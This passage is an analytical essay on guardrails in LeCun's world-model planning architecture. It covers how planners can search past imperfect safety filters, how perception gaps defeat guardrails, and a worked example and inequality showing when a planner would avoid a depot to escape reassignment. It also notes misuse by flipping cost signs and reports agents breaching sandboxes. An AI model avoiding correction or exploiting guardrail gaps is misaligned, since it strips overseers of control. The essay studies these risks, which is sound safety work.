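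In what LeCun calls Mode 1, a trained policy chooses the agent's actions without using the world model or the cost. The agent has only one world model, so it can plan for only one task at a time, but it can run several policies at once. It therefore trains policies to imitate its plans, and a busy agent might do much of its work in Mode 1. A new guardrail would not affect Mode 1 actions until the agent retrained the policies on new plans, unless a safety filter checked those actions in the meantime.

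So the claim that the system acts only by minimizing explicit costs holds for an agent that always plans, has fixed weights and has no critic. LeCun's agent has parts that make it more capable than that, but they also make its objective less explicit.

### What can a guardrail measure?

Guardrails that protect people are harder to write than guardrails on force, heat or battery charge, because a robot can measure those quantities directly but needs a trained perception network to recognize people. In LeCun's design, the configurator prepares perception to extract what the current task needs, and LeCun counts the ability to ignore irrelevant detail as an advantage of his world models. But guardrails are often about things that don't matter to the task. A robot could learn to deliver parcels well while representing a child and a litter bin in the same way, and a later guardrail about children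 would then fail. This kind of failure has been demonstrated in a maze, where the filter couldn't detect a block because the planner's latent state left it out.

A guardrail's meaning can change even if its formula stays the same. If the formula takes latent numbers as inputs and further training changes the encoder, a number that used to indicate the distance to the nearest person may come to indicate something else.

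Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, focuses his published criticism of the 2022 paper on the intrinsic cost. He accepts that the architecture might lead to AI that is controllable and even kind, but only if someone first solves the hard technical problem of writing an intrinsic cost that has this result. He compares the intrinsic cost to innate human drives, such as aversion to pain, and objects that the paper doesn't work out how it would function.

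The paper suggests, for example, that a robot could find people's company rewarding and their pain unpleasant. But a robot has no sensor for someone else's pain, so it would need a trained network to estimate it from faces and voices. Even with an accurate network, a planner could lower the perceived pain by helping the person, by turning its camera away, or by staying where there are no people. Ruling out the last two requires more cost terms, which may also have gaps.

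*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a reply to Byrnes, suggests changes to the architecture that might address his objections. LeCun doesn't appear to have answered Byrnes in print. He thinks AI will become safe through "iterative refinement", as cars and airplanes did. In remarks quoted in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI safety*, he accepts that getting this slightly wrong may hurt some people but says it won't wipe out humanity. In Seoul in October 2026, he added that AI advances gradually in many fields, so an AI that dominates people can't suddenly appear (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*).

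How much a replaceable objective helps with safety therefore depends largely on whether engineers will have the chance to correct a bad cost function after seeing what it does. They will have that chance with a delivery robot, but Byrnes is concerned with far more capable systems, where a mistake in the cost function might be harder to reverse. Experiments on today's planners can't show whether it would be.

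### Searching past a guardrail

A guardrail that recognizes nearly all harmful plans can still fail when a planner searches widely, because its worst mistake matters more than its average accuracy. Suppose that some harmful plans are shortcuts that the planner's objective ranks above any safe plan, and that the guardrail has a 1% chance of missing each one, independently of the others. The chance that it misses at least one is about 10% with ten shortcuts, 63% with 100, and 95% with 300. If it misses one, a thorough search will find that shortcut and choose it, because no penalty has been added to it.

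Experiments have shown this kind of selection with errors in world models, where longer searches found plans that looked better but were less successful. The harm in those experiments was a failed task in a simulator. It is an extrapolation to say that a much stronger planner would find dangerous plans nobody had thought of, but a reasonable one, because this requires only a better search and an incomplete cost function.

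In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Yann LeCun said that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and blamed badly designed sandboxes, the enclosures that were supposed to contain them (Forlini, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, 2026). In Seoul, he said that better system architecture and safety engineering can control such risks (金融界, *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型*, 2026).

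The incident doesn't test his design, because he distinguishes his planners from agents based on language models. But if the agents did exactly what they were asked, the request left out something important, and a hand-written cost can have the same fault. A sound sandbox limits the damage in either case because it doesn't rely on the objective being complete.

### Would a planner resist a new objective?

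LeCun has argued that intelligence alone doesn't produce a drive to dominate. Even without that drive, the way a planner scores future outcomes could favor plans that avoid a change of objective.

Suppose a robot delivers one parcel an hour in a ten-hour shift and earns a point for each. If it stops at the depot, a technician will reassign it to cleaning two hours into the shift. Avoiding the depot requires a detour that loses one delivery. Whether the planner takes the detour depends on how it scores the eight hours after the reassignment.

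| How the planner scores those hours | Call at the depot | Avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| By the delivery objective, predicting that it will be cleaning | 2 | 9 |
| By the delivery objective, assuming that it will still be delivering | 10 | 9 |
| By the cleaning objective, which gives 3 points an hour | 26 | 9 |

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Tom Everitt and colleagues distinguish the agents in the first two rows. Both evaluate future outcomes using their current reward function. A *TI-considering* agent also predicts how that function will change and accounts for the change. (TI stands for time inconsistency, the conflict between an agent's current and later aims.) A *TI-ignoring* agent predicts only the state of the world and looks for the best policy under its current function, as if that function would not change. It is simpler to build because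 it doesn't have to predict future reward functions or work backward through its future choices.

In the example, only the TI-considering agent avoids the technician. The agent in the third row has the opposite fault: it would try to get an easier objective, because it scores each hour by whatever objective is in force during that hour.

The incentive in the first row can be written as a condition. Let the horizon be $H$ hours, let the swap come after $k$ hours, let each hour of the new work be worth $u$ by the old objective, and let avoiding the swap cost $c$. Avoidance scores better if

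$$(H-k)(1-u) > c.$$

Here the left side is 8 and $c$ is 1. If the new task were a slightly different delivery round, with $u = 0.9$, the left side would be 0.8 and the robot would accept the change. With a horizon of two hours, the left side would be zero whatever the new task. Nav2's planner looks 2.8 seconds ahead, so it could gain only by avoiding a swap that was about to happen.

Ordinary MPC has a further protection because it behaves like the TI-ignoring agent. It scores a sequence of actions as if it would carry out all of them, although it will plan again after the first. A swap changes which actions the robot will choose later, but the world model takes those actions as inputs and doesn't predict them. Even if the model predicted that the technician would type in a new objective, the planner would still score plans in which the robot delivers parcels all day. Most learned world models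 couldn't predict the edit anyway, since they train on images and actions with no record of anyone changing the objective. None of the experiments described earlier reports a planner that resisted a new goal or cost.

More advanced designs could lose both protections. In hierarchical planning, which AMI Labs and others hope to make practical, a single high-level action such as "do the afternoon round" covers hours of smaller decisions. To predict the result of that action, the high-level model must predict what the robot will do. If the training data included reassignments, the model could learn that a stop at the depot is followed by fewer deliveries. The planner would then resemble the TI-considering agent, planning hours ahead.

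A critic could have the same effect even with a short horizon. If it had learned from past shifts that were all scored by the delivery objective, it would give a poor value to states near the technician. These are inferences from how the parts work, and the evidence so far neither confirms nor refutes them.

A planner that ignores future changes to its objective or constraints also has disadvantages. A delivery robot may collect a parcel ten minutes before being reassigned and leave it undelivered. The planner also gives no weight to staying within reach of its operator. If the shortest route goes through a tunnel without a radio signal, the robot takes it, even when the operator is about to send a new speed limit. A designer who wants the robot to remain correctable has to add that to the objective, for example as a constraint on signal strength, which the model must then be able to predict.

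### Who may change the objective?

An interface that accepts any cost function also accepts harmful ones. In the evasion test by Sobal and colleagues, reversing the sign of the cost function made a planner flee instead of approach. The reverse edit would make a robot that keeps away from people follow them. An attacker would need data and a training run to change an ordinary trained policy this way. That is a weaker barrier than it sounds, because one of the methods described earlier trains a new policy in under ten minutes once a suitable world model exists. A policy that takes its goal as an input is about as exposed to this attack as a planner.

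LeCun's 2022 paper deals with part of this problem by making the intrinsic cost immutable, both to learning and to "external modifications", to prevent the agent from drifting toward bad behavior. This should stop a user or a remote attacker from deleting a guardrail. It would also stop the operator from adding one at run time, although the ability to do so is supposed to be the advantage of an explicit objective. Immutability is also hard to combine with iterative refinement unless the manufacturer can replace the whole module.

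One compromise is to let many people add constraints but very few remove them. An added hard constraint can only shrink the set of permitted plans, so it can't permit a plan that was forbidden before, but it can still do harm. The vehicle in the safety-filter example could stop from 10 m/s in 10 meters, but it needs 25 meters if someone adds a comfort rule that limits braking to 2 m/s². Software that tests a new limit against the machine's current state therefore also has to check how it affects the existing limits.

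People allowed to change only the task should not be able to weaken the guardrails, which is another reason to make the guardrails hard constraints instead of penalties. But hard constraints don't prevent harmful tasks that satisfy them. The language-controlled robot in *Hey Robot!* accepted the instruction "follow the closest human" within seconds, and its collision constraints stayed in force. This was harmless in the experiment, but the same cost function would let someone use the robot to follow a stranger home without touching them.

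An explicit objective makes such misuse easier to investigate. The software can record every version of the cost function and who entered it, and an investigator can read what the robot was told to do. A record of changes to a policy's weights would be much harder to interpret.
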